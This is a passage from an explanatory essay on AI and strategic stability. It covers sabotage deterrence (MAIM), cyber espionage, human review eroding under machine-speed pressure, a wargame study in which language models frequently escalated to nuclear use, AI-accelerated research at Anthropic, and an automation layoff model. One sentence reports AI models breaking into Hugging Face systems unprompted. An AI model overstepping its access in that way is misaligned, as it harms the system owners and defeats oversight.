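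Fearon himself doubts that AI could shift power between nuclear states enough to give either side a reason to attack or sabotage the other early. In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI won't let any country safely invade a nuclear power whose forces are properly set up. The weaker country can also respond to threats to its vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war, so nuclear weapons limit how much it could later be forced to concede. If Fearon is right, most of the pressure on the United States and China to act early would come from mistaken beliefs.

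Mistaken beliefs can still cause an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise about the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought the first country to get AGI would have an advantage favoured a more aggressive American response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The exercise supports the idea that beliefs influence such decisions, although the participants faced no real consequences.

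Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. They want leaders to understand how powerful AI may become, but leaders who believe this may be more willing to attack. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AI's military potential when its rival is insecure. He admits that the US government has little control over this, because companies raise money by making bold claims.

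China may also have little interest in stopping American progress. Mueller suggests that its leaders could let the United States reach AGI first, steal or copy the results, and try to put them to better use. In that case, an attack would destroy research that China hoped to use. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, China can probably follow technical progress inside American projects, but influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that scaling up language models will lead to superintelligence.

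### Threatening sabotage instead of war

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that states manage the danger by threatening to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. The paper calls this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who co-founded the data company Scale AI.

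A state that saw a rival trying to gain overwhelming power through AI would start with limited measures, such as secretly corrupting the training of a model. If the rival carried on, the state could move to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. A rival that expected this escalation would have less reason to try. The rival can't credibly promise to use overwhelming power gently, so other states can use the threat of sabotage to try to stop it from getting that power.

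Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that AI projects are easy targets. The largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, many laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Under the original proposal, states would also try to limit escalation by discussing which projects they find threatening, allowing some inspection, and building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

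The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each Cold War superpower could still retaliate after a nuclear first strike. But under MAIM, a state acts before its rival has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is limited because Iran, unlike China and Russia, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

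In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that it is unclear whether the proposal predicts what states will do or recommends it. A defender of the proposal conceded in the comments that the paper proposing it could have been clearer, but argued that it does both. On this view, states already have the means and motive to sabotage each other's projects, and they should try to keep those projects vulnerable.

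The model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives the prediction some support. In it, the United States and China would grow most by cooperating, but in a single round each does better by sabotaging the other, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Repeating the game makes the problem worse, whereas in the RAND model of the AI race described earlier, repetition could help sustain restraint. Adding a shared risk of catastrophe to Root's model can create conditions for cooperation.

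### Knowing when to act

Sabotage can deter a rival only if states can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that they often couldn't. Satellites can photograph data centres, and trade records can reveal chip purchases, but neither shows whether a laboratory has found a better algorithm. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the model's low cost surprised senior American officials and many leading developers.

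A state could also raise a false alarm. In one of Arnold's examples, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when China is only preparing a national cloud computing service. Such errors would be common even with good intelligence if real breakthroughs were rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that an intelligence agency would sound the alarm 90% of the time if the rival was close and 10% of the time if it wasn't. An alarm would then be right only about one time in three.

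The agency could wait for stronger evidence, but it would then miss more real breakthroughs, and it might not be able to wait long. Each side might also fear that the other was about to sabotage it because of a false alarm, and so attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes conflict more likely, but reply that this would be true of any race to superintelligence. They think inspections and regular talks would make errors less likely than if each state acted on its own suspicions.

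Even with perfect information, a state would still have to decide which activity should trigger sabotage. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that this line may come too late, because those systems could improve too fast for a rival to respond. AI also takes over research gradually. A company might automate coding this year, experiment design next year and most of the remaining work after that, with no single step that would justify an attack.

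If the line is moved earlier, a ban on dangerous progress could also cover much useful progress, because a model that is better at ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often improve it further after training. A foreign government would have to make the same predictions from outside.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts, automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact line. The United States has never said precisely how destructive a cyberattack would have to be before it responded with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested this by taking down its power grid. But a state knows that shutting down another's power grid is an extraordinary act, while a company may see automating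 a little more of its research as routine.

The proposal relies on inspections to make the line clearer. According to MIRI, this is circular if states are meant to get inspections by threatening sabotage, because they would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. They could threaten something easier to identify, such as a rival's other industries, but that would be closer to blackmail than self-defence.

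### Would a rival believe the threat?

A threat of sabotage is convincing only if the sabotage would probably work and the threatening state would dare to carry it out. MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a large AI project. Developers save copies of their models during training, so they could go back to an earlier version after an attack. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In two series of role-playing exercises about superintelligence, the American and Chinese sides often secretly sabotaged each other, and both continued more slowly.

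Delaying a rival helps somewhat if the saboteur can use the time to catch up, because a smaller gap means a smaller shift in power. It helps little if the sabotage sets both sides back by the same amount of time.

Physical attacks would be harder to carry out and much more dangerous. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States warned it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might choose to live with American dominance rather than risk such a response.

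The threat of sabotage may also fail to make a state give up its project. Iskander Rehman and other RAND researchers observed that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. Suppose the project is worth 10 and sabotage has an 80% chance of stopping it. Giving up is worth 0, while carrying on is worth 2 on average, before subtracting losses from wasted investment or further punishment. The threat works only if those losses exceed 2. Harsher punishment would deter more, but it would also bring the two sides closer to war.

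Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat of sabotage can help even when it doesn't stop the project. A rival that expected sabotage would have to spend money and effort on protection, which would slow it down. It might also choose a safer approach if other states made clear that fully automated research would provoke the strongest reaction. And if it ignored repeated warnings, other states could judge its intentions more easily.

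This reply is strongest for small, early acts of sabotage, which take little effort and can carry a warning. These acts are also the most likely to become routine. Mueller notes that making an attack less likely to succeed won't deter an attacker that loses almost nothing by trying. Threatening retaliation won't deter an attacker that expects to stay anonymous. A careful government might therefore reject war but approve one cyberattack after another because each seems safe on its own.

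### Spying that looks like an attack

Governments would watch each other largely by hacking into each other's computers. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), Ben Buchanan applied the security dilemma to this kind of spying. A state may break into a rival's network for defensive reasons, for example to learn what the rival's hackers are planning. If the rival discovers the intrusion, it can't easily tell the motive, because access that lets someone copy files may also let them corrupt or delete files.

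A serious cyberattack on a well-protected network can take months or years to prepare, so a state that wants the option of attacking in a crisis has to break in while relations are still calm. An intruder who is only gathering intelligence may look to the rival much like one preparing an attack. The rival may respond by breaking into more of the first state's networks, which makes the first state more worried.

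Officials have misread intrusions before. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military networks and officials suspected Iraq. The culprits were two teenagers in California and an Israeli who had coached them.

A foreign agency that wanted to know how close an AI company was to superintelligence would look for access to its training runs. It could use the same access to ruin those runs or steal the model. The company would probably respond by improving its security, which would protect it from sabotage but leave the foreign government less informed about its progress and perhaps more afraid.

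AI could make such intrusions much easier. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, explains that cyberattacks have rarely had broad and lasting effects, partly because attackers struggle to predict what their operations will do and to assemble enough experts. AI agents could ease the shortage of experts, so a state that once had the staff to enter ten important networks might enter a thousand. Even if it only wanted information, its rivals would find many more intrusions and have more chances to misread them.

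The effect of speed is less clear. If AI shortened the preparation for an attack from months to days, a state would have less need to break in years ahead, which would remove one reason for intruding in peacetime. But a newly discovered intruder might be only hours from doing damage, so the defender would have less time to work out what the intruder wanted. That would make it more appealing to let software respond automatically.

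AI also makes it harder to know who is responsible for an attack. Wildeford and Delaney warn that an AI system could imitate another country's coding style. AI models can also break into systems without anyone ordering them to, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face in July 2026. If a company's model did the same to a foreign ministry, the ministry might reasonably assume that a government was behind it.

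AI should help defenders too. It could find intruders sooner and show more quickly whether their tools were built to steal or to destroy. Fearon expects any large advance in cyberattack to come with a large advance in defence, and thinks the net effect is unclear if both sides have similar AI. A state whose AI was much weaker than its rival's would get less of this help, and it would already have the most reason to fear the future.

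### Riding out a rival's lead

A state has less reason to attack early if it expects to survive its rival's success. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States put itself in this position by making its AI industry better able to withstand attack and by developing ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The strategy aims neither to win the race to AGI nor to slow it down. It draws on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

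In the worked example, the aim is to raise the first state's later share from 0.3 to above one-third. The first state then has no reason to fight, even if its rival gets further ahead and breaks every promise.

Mazarr, also at RAND, suggests a related approach in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep investing so that neither fell far behind, and prepare their societies for cyberattacks and other disasters. He argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, not on constant threats to attack first. He accepts that promises alone wouldn't be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little.

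Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no country suddenly gains an advantage in everything. But the value of a six-month lead depends on the pace of progress. A country six months ahead would have AI systems about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's if capability doubled every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubled every month. By speeding up progress, automated AI research could therefore turn a tolerable gap into a frightening one even if the lead stayed at six months.

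The two camps also disagree about whether countries should protect their data centres. RAND's researchers want to make them harder to attack, so that nobody is tempted to try. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a heavily protected project would look like a bid for dominance and would take away the rival's means of stopping it. Protection also takes years to build, which creates a smaller version of the commitment problem, because a rival that saw its chance for sabotage disappearing might act before the work was finished.

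Some kinds of protection avoid this difficulty. A country that improves its hospitals' cybersecurity or keeps spare parts for its power grid can better withstand a rival's AI without becoming more able to attack anyone. Such measures help most in the country that is behind, because it has the strongest reason to act early. The leader might even gain by helping to pay for them, though this would make its rival harder to coerce.

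## Why would people hand urgent decisions to AI they do not fully trust?

A government worried about a rival's future strength usually has months or years to respond, but people working in air defence, share trading or network security may have hours or only seconds. If they think their own decision would come too late, they may let AI decide, even if they don't trust it much and would rather decide themselves.

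Suppose an air-defence unit receives 100 alarms, half of them false. A person can check only half of the alarms in time, and judges 95% of those correctly. An AI system checks them all in time, but judges only 80% correctly. The person would miss about 26 of the 50 real attacks and fire at about one false alarm. The AI would miss 10 real attacks and fire at 10 false alarms. A commander who mainly fears missing an attack has good reason to choose the AI, despite its worse judgement.

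### How review becomes the slowest step

Suppose a military headquarters takes ten minutes to respond to a threat. Its staff need eight minutes to work out what is happening and propose a response, and a commander spends two minutes reviewing it. Dropping the review would cut the total time by a fifth. If AI then reduces the staff work to one minute, the whole response takes three minutes, and dropping the review would cut that by two thirds.

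If the enemy also takes three minutes, the headquarters can keep its review without falling behind. If the enemy drops its own review and responds in one minute, the commander's review leaves the headquarters two minutes slower. Both sides might prefer a slower war with people in charge, but each has to trust the other not to speed up. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* says a human check in such a contest "can be both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage".

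Organisations can weaken a review without abolishing it by giving reviewers too much to check. A reviewer who needs ten minutes to check a recommendation properly can check 48 in an eight-hour shift. If 600 arrive, the reviewer can check 8% of them properly and let the rest through, or spend 48 seconds on each. The organisation could hire a dozen more reviewers, but that would use up much of the money that automation was meant to save.

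A person has formal authority over a decision if the rules require their approval, but they have effective control only if they could notice a mistake and would be free to stop it. An organisation can't tell from approval records whether a reviewer has effective control. If an AI system is right 98% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything will also be right 98% of the time. To find out whether the reviewer is checking, the organisation would have to insert deliberate errors and count how many the reviewer caught.

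An AI's good results can make its advice harder to refuse. Axios' *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021) describes younger officers who used AI to outperform more experienced ones, but questions how free commanders would be to reject AI recommendations in a war fought at machine speed. An officer who wrongly overrules a successful system has more to explain than one who follows its bad advice and can share the blame.

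*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) argues that this kind of reliance can reinforce itself. People most want help with problems that are hard to understand, such as long-term strategy, where they are also least likely to notice bad advice. If they don't notice the errors, they trust the system more and see less reason to pay for oversight. Others see them using it and do the same, and people get less practice making such judgements themselves. This can happen without any deadline. When governments rely on AI in this way across thousands of small decisions, citizens may lose influence too.

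### Fighting at machine speed

Robert Work, then the second most senior civilian at the US Department of Defense, said in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015) that only humans should decide when to use lethal force. But he also said that troops under attack at machine speed needed a machine to protect them. His example was Israel's Iron Dome, which calculates where incoming rockets will land and doesn't fire at those heading for empty ground. He also thought people were too slow to fight off a determined cyberattack.

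At a later event, Work said the United States would delegate authority to machines only for tasks too fast for human reactions, such as cyber or electronic warfare, the NZ Herald reported. He expected authoritarian governments to find autonomous weapons more attractive, because such weapons keep power in the hands of a few leaders. But he told Paul Scharre, for the book *Army of None* (2018), that the United States might have to reconsider if adversaries adopted autonomous weapons and their machine speed put it at an operational disadvantage.

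This restraint depends on what rivals do, as does Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors, but rivals' restraint may be even harder to check in war. A drone that waits for a person's approval can look the same as one that doesn't, and a software update could quickly remove the approval step. By 2019, after leaving office, Work was arguing more strongly that people would have to delegate. "There's no way a human can keep up," he said of war at machine speed, in an interview quoted in HotAir's *Coming soon to a battlefield* (2019).

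Armed forces also have reasons to resist handing urgent decisions to AI. Horowitz points out that they want their weapons to work, and that the difficulty of testing AI is a major obstacle to its use in the American military. Leaders want to control how a war escalates. In Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre says people often handle new situations better than machines. His examples of weapons that fire without waiting for a person are defensive systems that shoot down rockets and missiles under the supervision of someone who can intervene.

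People already use AI to help choose targets or plan operations. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites news reports that the US military used Anthropic's Claude in its raid against Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in its campaign against Iran. Neither case by itself shows how carefully officers checked the model's output.

More detailed, though disputed, evidence comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *+972 Magazine* about Lavender, an AI system that marked people as suspected militants. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although officers knew that the system was wrong about 10% of the time. At that rate, a reviewer could approve 180 people an hour, about 18 of them wrongly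 identified, and checking their sex would catch few of the errors. The Israeli military denied this account and said its analysts had to verify each target independently.

If the officers were right, they had formal authority but little real control. They blamed superiors who kept demanding more targets, not an enemy with faster machines, so the case is better evidence that review can become a formality than that a rival's speed causes this.

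ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human to decide before an autonomous weapon kills. Five seconds might be enough to stop an obvious mistake, such as a missile locking on to an ambulance, but not to check who the target is. The proposal lets commanders waive the rule and exempts time-critical defence, where the pressure to hurry is greatest. Without those exceptions, the rule could leave soldiers unable to stop an incoming missile.

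Fast conventional weapons can also affect nuclear decisions. Horowitz writes that a country that expects to lose a conventional war very quickly might let lower-ranking commanders order a nuclear launch, or rely more on launch on warning. Leaders in a hurry are also more likely to trust their first intuition. But nuclear-armed states already plan for conventional defeat, so a faster defeat wouldn't necessarily make them abandon those plans.

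### Advice in a simulated nuclear crisis

Work also worried about AI that only gives advice. He imagined a system in a Chinese command centre warning that the Americans were about to attack and recommending a pre-emptive strike (Breaking Defense, 2019). Officers with only minutes to respond might follow that recommendation even if they had full authority to reject it.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied how language models behave in this kind of crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

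At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened strategic strikes, which are much larger. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases random accidents in the simulation escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choices. No model used any of the eight options for making concessions. When one side took a nuclear step, from raising its alert level to launching an attack, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

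Deadlines seemed to affect GPT-5.2 most. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost all four against other models. With one, it used them in every game and won six of eight. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne couldn't completely separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the storyline.

The rules also rewarded aggression. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough territorial lead won the game, so a player had little to gain by conceding. Players could still avoid nuclear use under these rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over an alliance, neither side went further than nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

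The study tests models in a game, not governments, and 21 games are too few for precise estimates. Newer models may also behave differently. Payne writes in *Shall we play a game?* (2026) that nobody is giving ChatGPT the nuclear codes, but models are starting to advise human strategists. A military that wants such advice should at least test its models with deadlines, because a model that looks cautious without a deadline may become aggressive under one, when officers have the least time to question it.

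### When automated traders moved too fast

Systems that each work as designed can still cause harm together if they react to one another faster than people can intervene. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within about half an hour. The two US market regulators reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

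At 2:32 that afternoon, with markets already nervous, an investment fund started selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value followed the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The fund's program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then began trading them among themselves. This increased the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

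Many other firms had programmed their systems to stop trading if prices moved too far, so that people could check what was going on. Each pause was sensible, but it also removed a possible buyer, and prices fell further. A few shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000.

At 2:45 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers then came back and their price began to recover, though trading in many individual shares stayed chaotic for several more minutes. Five seconds was far too short for anyone to study the market, but the halt applied to every trader at once, so nobody lost a sale or a bargain to a faster rival by waiting.

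Regulators expanded this kind of protection. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in certain large companies' shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. A system introduced in 2013 blocks trades outside a moving price range and pauses trading in a share if its price stays at the edge of that range for 15 seconds. If the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, all trading normally stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The 7% rule halted trading on four days in March 2020.

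Halts can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 halts in individual shares and funds made it hard for traders to work out what a fund was worth when some of the shares it held weren't trading. Still, exchanges have two advantages over armies. They can stop everyone at once, and they can cancel some of the worst trades afterwards, as they did in 2010.

### Patching networks in 2026

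Network defenders face a similar problem, but nobody can halt the attackers. In its assessment of the cyber threat to 2027, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expected AI to have its most significant effect by helping people find and exploit software flaws. In May 2026 the agency warned of a "patch wave", a surge of urgent updates to fix such flaws, according to OECD's *UK NCSC Warns of AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerability Exploitation* (2026). The Record reported that the agency advised organisations to start with internet-connected systems and automate their updates where possible.

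The centre also warned that organisations might have to give up some old systems that nobody could secure. Officials cited by The Record said Britain was already facing more serious cyber incidents than ever. Nationally significant attacks were happening several times a week, and hostile foreign states were behind most of them. These states can attack without AI, so the figures don't measure how much AI had added to the danger.

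Once a patch is released, attackers can also compare the old software with the new, work out what the flaw was and attack anyone who hasn't installed the update. But a patch can itself do damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals.

Suppose an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage that would cost a company 100. Five days of testing would catch the fault, saving an expected 2. If attackers have a 0.1% chance each day of exploiting the flaw and causing damage of 300, the delay has an expected cost of 1.5, so the company should test first. If AI doubles the attackers' chances, the delay costs 3, and the company would do better to install the patch immediately. A two-day test that caught 80% of faults would be better still, saving 1.6 at a cost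 of 1.2. The company might need AI to test that quickly, and would then be delegating part of the check as well.

Companies are under less pressure than the number of flaws suggests, because attackers exploit only a small share of them. A company that could tell which flaws those were could patch them quickly and test the other patches properly. So most companies probably don't have to choose between careless patching and disaster, though those with old systems and few staff have less choice.

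Finding flaws helps only if someone can deal with them. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* reports the agency's advice that organisations using AI to search their own software for flaws should give it only the access it needs and preferably keep it in a test environment. A defender could go further and let AI strike back at intruders, but the AI might then attack a foreign state that had broken in only to protect itself.

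### Using AI to build AI

AI companies are also relying on AI to speed up their own research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied this at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and staff surveys and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI.

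Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the test results, and falls to 1.4 times if METR includes other companies' models. Progress on tasks with clear answers may also be a poor guide to progress on messier work. But METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress from speeding up further.

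METR's figures measure speed, not how carefully people check the AI's work. But the reasoning about the headquarters also applies here. If AI writes and tests code much faster, human approval takes up a larger share of each project's time, so a company in a close race gains more by hurrying the people who approve the code.

Outside reviewers have the same difficulty. If the pace of progress doubles, as much changes during an 11-week assessment as used to change in 22 weeks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold by then. METR published the review in November, nearly four months after the date of the models it assessed.

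Competition also limited what METR could tell the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. That may have been reasonable, since publishing research methods could intensify the race, but it means outsiders have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust.

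### When can people afford to be slower?

Slower review is easiest to justify when a mistaken action would be very harmful. In the air-defence example, the person becomes the better choice once firing at a false alarm is about twice as bad as missing a real attack. Automation makes sense for Iron Dome because a mistaken shot usually wastes an interceptor, while a missed rocket may hit a town. The case for a human check is much stronger if the false alarm might be an airliner, and stronger still for a nuclear launch.

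People can also let a machine take the first step when that step can be undone, which a missile launch can't be. For example, a security system could disconnect a suspicious computer within a second and leave an engineer to decide whether to wipe it. If the alarm was false, the company loses some working time but no data.

Decision-makers also have more time when they can survive a mistake. A country confident that it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack can wait to see whether a warning is real, and a hospital with good backups can take longer to test a software patch. Neither has to act as fast as its opponent, because each could survive a successful first attack.

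Even in combat, the faster side doesn't always win. Lieutenant General Hinote, in remarks published by the National Academies, warned that assuming faster is always better can be dangerous. He pointed out that the military strategist John Boyd, whose ideas people often use to justify quick decisions, also emphasised feedback, which lets commanders see what their last action did and adjust. A force that acts ten times before learning the result of its first action may repeat the same mistake each time.

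AI developers have more time than any air-defence crew. A rival that gains two weeks may win customers or get closer to a breakthrough, but this causes no immediate physical damage, and the slower company can usually still catch up. Anthropic's planned 14-day wait before using a new model to help build the next one would give its staff some of that time. Whether they have effective control will depend on what they can learn in those two weeks and whether they can extend the wait if the findings worry them.

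## Can AI lead firms and workers into choices that leave them all worse off?

People also hand work to AI because it is cheap. A firm that keeps paying staff for work its rivals have automated has higher costs than they do, so it may feel it has to automate too. But workers buy what firms sell, so if many firms lay people off at once, all of them may lose sales.

### Who bears the lost sales

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models how this could happen. In a simplified version, five similar firms sell to the same customers. Replacing one worker with AI saves a firm 10, but the worker then spends 15 less on what the five firms sell. That loss is split equally, so each firm loses 3 in sales, but the firm that replaced the worker still gains 7 overall. If every firm replaces one worker, each saves 10 but loses 15 in sales, which leaves it 5 worse off.

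If only one firm chose not to automate, it would still lose 12 because of the others' layoffs and would save nothing. Automating is therefore better for each firm whatever the others do, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Managers could foresee the whole problem and still automate.

In the full model there are *N* firms, and each job pays a wage *w*. AI can do the same work for *c*, so automating a job saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Workers spend a share *λ* of their income on the industry's products. If they lose their jobs, new work or benefits replace a share *η* of their wages. Each automated job therefore takes this much out of the industry's sales:

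*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*

Each firm bears only *ℓ*/*N* of that. Firms automate the easiest jobs first, and the cost of fitting AI into the remaining ones rises at a rate *k*. If a firm automates a share *a* of its jobs, and the average share across all firms is *ā*, its profit per job changes by

*sa* − *ℓā* − ½*ka*².

The firm does best by automating a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its jobs, whatever its rivals do. The firms' combined profit would be highest at a lower share, (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. (Neither share can go below 0 or above 1.) The gap grows with the number of firms. A monopolist has no gap because it bears the whole loss itself.

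Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use a milder illustration than the five-firm example. They suppose that AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and workers recover 30% of any lost wages. With a wage of 20, automating a job then saves 14 and removes only 7 of demand, so some automation is good for the firms. If *k* is 28 and there are a great many firms, they automate half their jobs when a quarter would be best for them. At a quarter, profit per job would be about 0.9 higher than before anyone automated. At half, that gain is gone, and twice as many people have lost their jobs. If workers spent any more of their income with those firms, or AI saved any less, automation would leave the firms worse off than when they started, as in the five-firm example.

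### Taxes, basic income and pacts

The remedy that works in the model is a tax on each automated job equal to the loss that falls on other firms, *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*), which is 12 in the five-firm example. A firm that automated would save 10, pay 12 in tax and lose 3 in sales, so it keeps the worker. Any tax above 7 would have the same effect here, but a tax of 12 also leads firms to the right choice for other jobs. If automating a different job saved 20 and destroyed the same 15 of demand, the firm would gain 5 after tax and lost sales, which equals the five firms' combined gain before tax.

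Such a tax would be harder to collect because a government would have to work out which jobs a firm had automated, perhaps from payroll and purchasing records. Firms might also move the work abroad.

A universal basic income doesn't change a firm's decision to automate, because people get it whether or not they have a job. Suppose it brought each of the five firms an extra 5 in sales. That would offset their losses from all automating, but each firm would still gain 7 by replacing its worker. A basic income could even make the problem worse by attracting more firms to the industry, since each would then bear a smaller share of the lost spending. Payments only to people who lose their jobs would reduce the lost spending. If wage insurance halved that loss to 7.5, all five firms could automate and gain 2.5 each, leaving aside who paid for the insurance.

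Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reverse this advice for an economy in which AI does nearly everything. Once AI is so cheap that automating every job maximises the firms' combined profit, there is nothing for a tax on automation to correct. People without wages would still need an income, and a basic income funded by a tax on profits would help provide it.

A voluntary pact fails because each member gains 7 by breaking it. Rivals can't easily see how much of its work a firm has automated, and by the time they find out, the firm may have spent too much on the new system to go back. A binding pact would need only four of the five firms. Together they would bear 12 of each 15 lost, more than the 10 they save by automating, so they would hold back. Three firms would bear only 9 and would still automate. A binding pact would also need an enforcer, and competition law might treat it as a cartel.

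### Does the lost spending disappear?

The argument holds only if displaced workers' spending stays lost. If they soon found equally well-paid work, *η* would be 1 and the problem would vanish. If the new jobs paid better, firms would automate too little, because rivals would get most of the extra sales.

History gives some support to both sides. Past technologies eventually created new jobs, but people who lost theirs in mass layoffs have often earned less for years. AI may also take over fewer jobs than its abilities suggest. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* recalls that ten years ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet radiologists are now in greater demand because reading scans is only one of their tasks. The economist Anton Korinek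 doubts that history is a guide, arguing in Fortune (2026) that if developers build AGI, it won't be another Industrial Revolution.

Falling prices are an objection that is harder to answer. In the basic model, firms produce as much after automating as before and sell it all for whatever customers will pay. Lower demand therefore reduces prices, and anyone who still has an income can buy the same goods for less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count wages and profits in money, which leaves this gain out. They accept that their measure understates the benefit to consumers when AI also raises output. So the model shows that firms and workers can both end up with less money, but not that both can end up able to buy less.

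Investment can replace lost spending too. An owner who uses the savings to build a data centre pays builders and electricians, who spend their wages. Even if owners save the money, interest rates should fall, which encourages other people to borrow and spend. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that in an economy without frictions this would replace all the lost demand and leave no case for their tax. They think demand is still lost when interest rates are already near zero, or when laid-off workers can't borrow against future earnings.

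The United States doesn't currently meet the condition about interest rates. The economist MacDonell, responding to a similar scenario of an AI-driven slump, told Finviz that the American economy was short of supply rather than demand and that the Federal Reserve still had room to cut rates. It's more plausible that people without jobs struggle to borrow, though this affects some households much more than others.

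Automation could also make many people poorer without any shortage of customers. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models an adverse scenario in which automation raises the income of highly skilled workers but lowers both total consumption and the income of less skilled workers. The capital stock falls by about a fifth. The paper warns against attributing these declines to a separate demand effect, so a tax designed to protect demand might be the wrong remedy.

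### When each firm waits for the others

Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, reply directly to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas. They agree that one firm's payroll pays for another's sales, but argue that the result can be a stag hunt instead of a prisoner's dilemma. The firms in their model, such as law practices and design studios, all use AI already. Each chooses between keeping a team of specialists to work with the AI and letting the AI do most of the work. A team costs the same however much the firm sells, but clients pay more for what it produces, so it is worth keeping only if there are enough sales.

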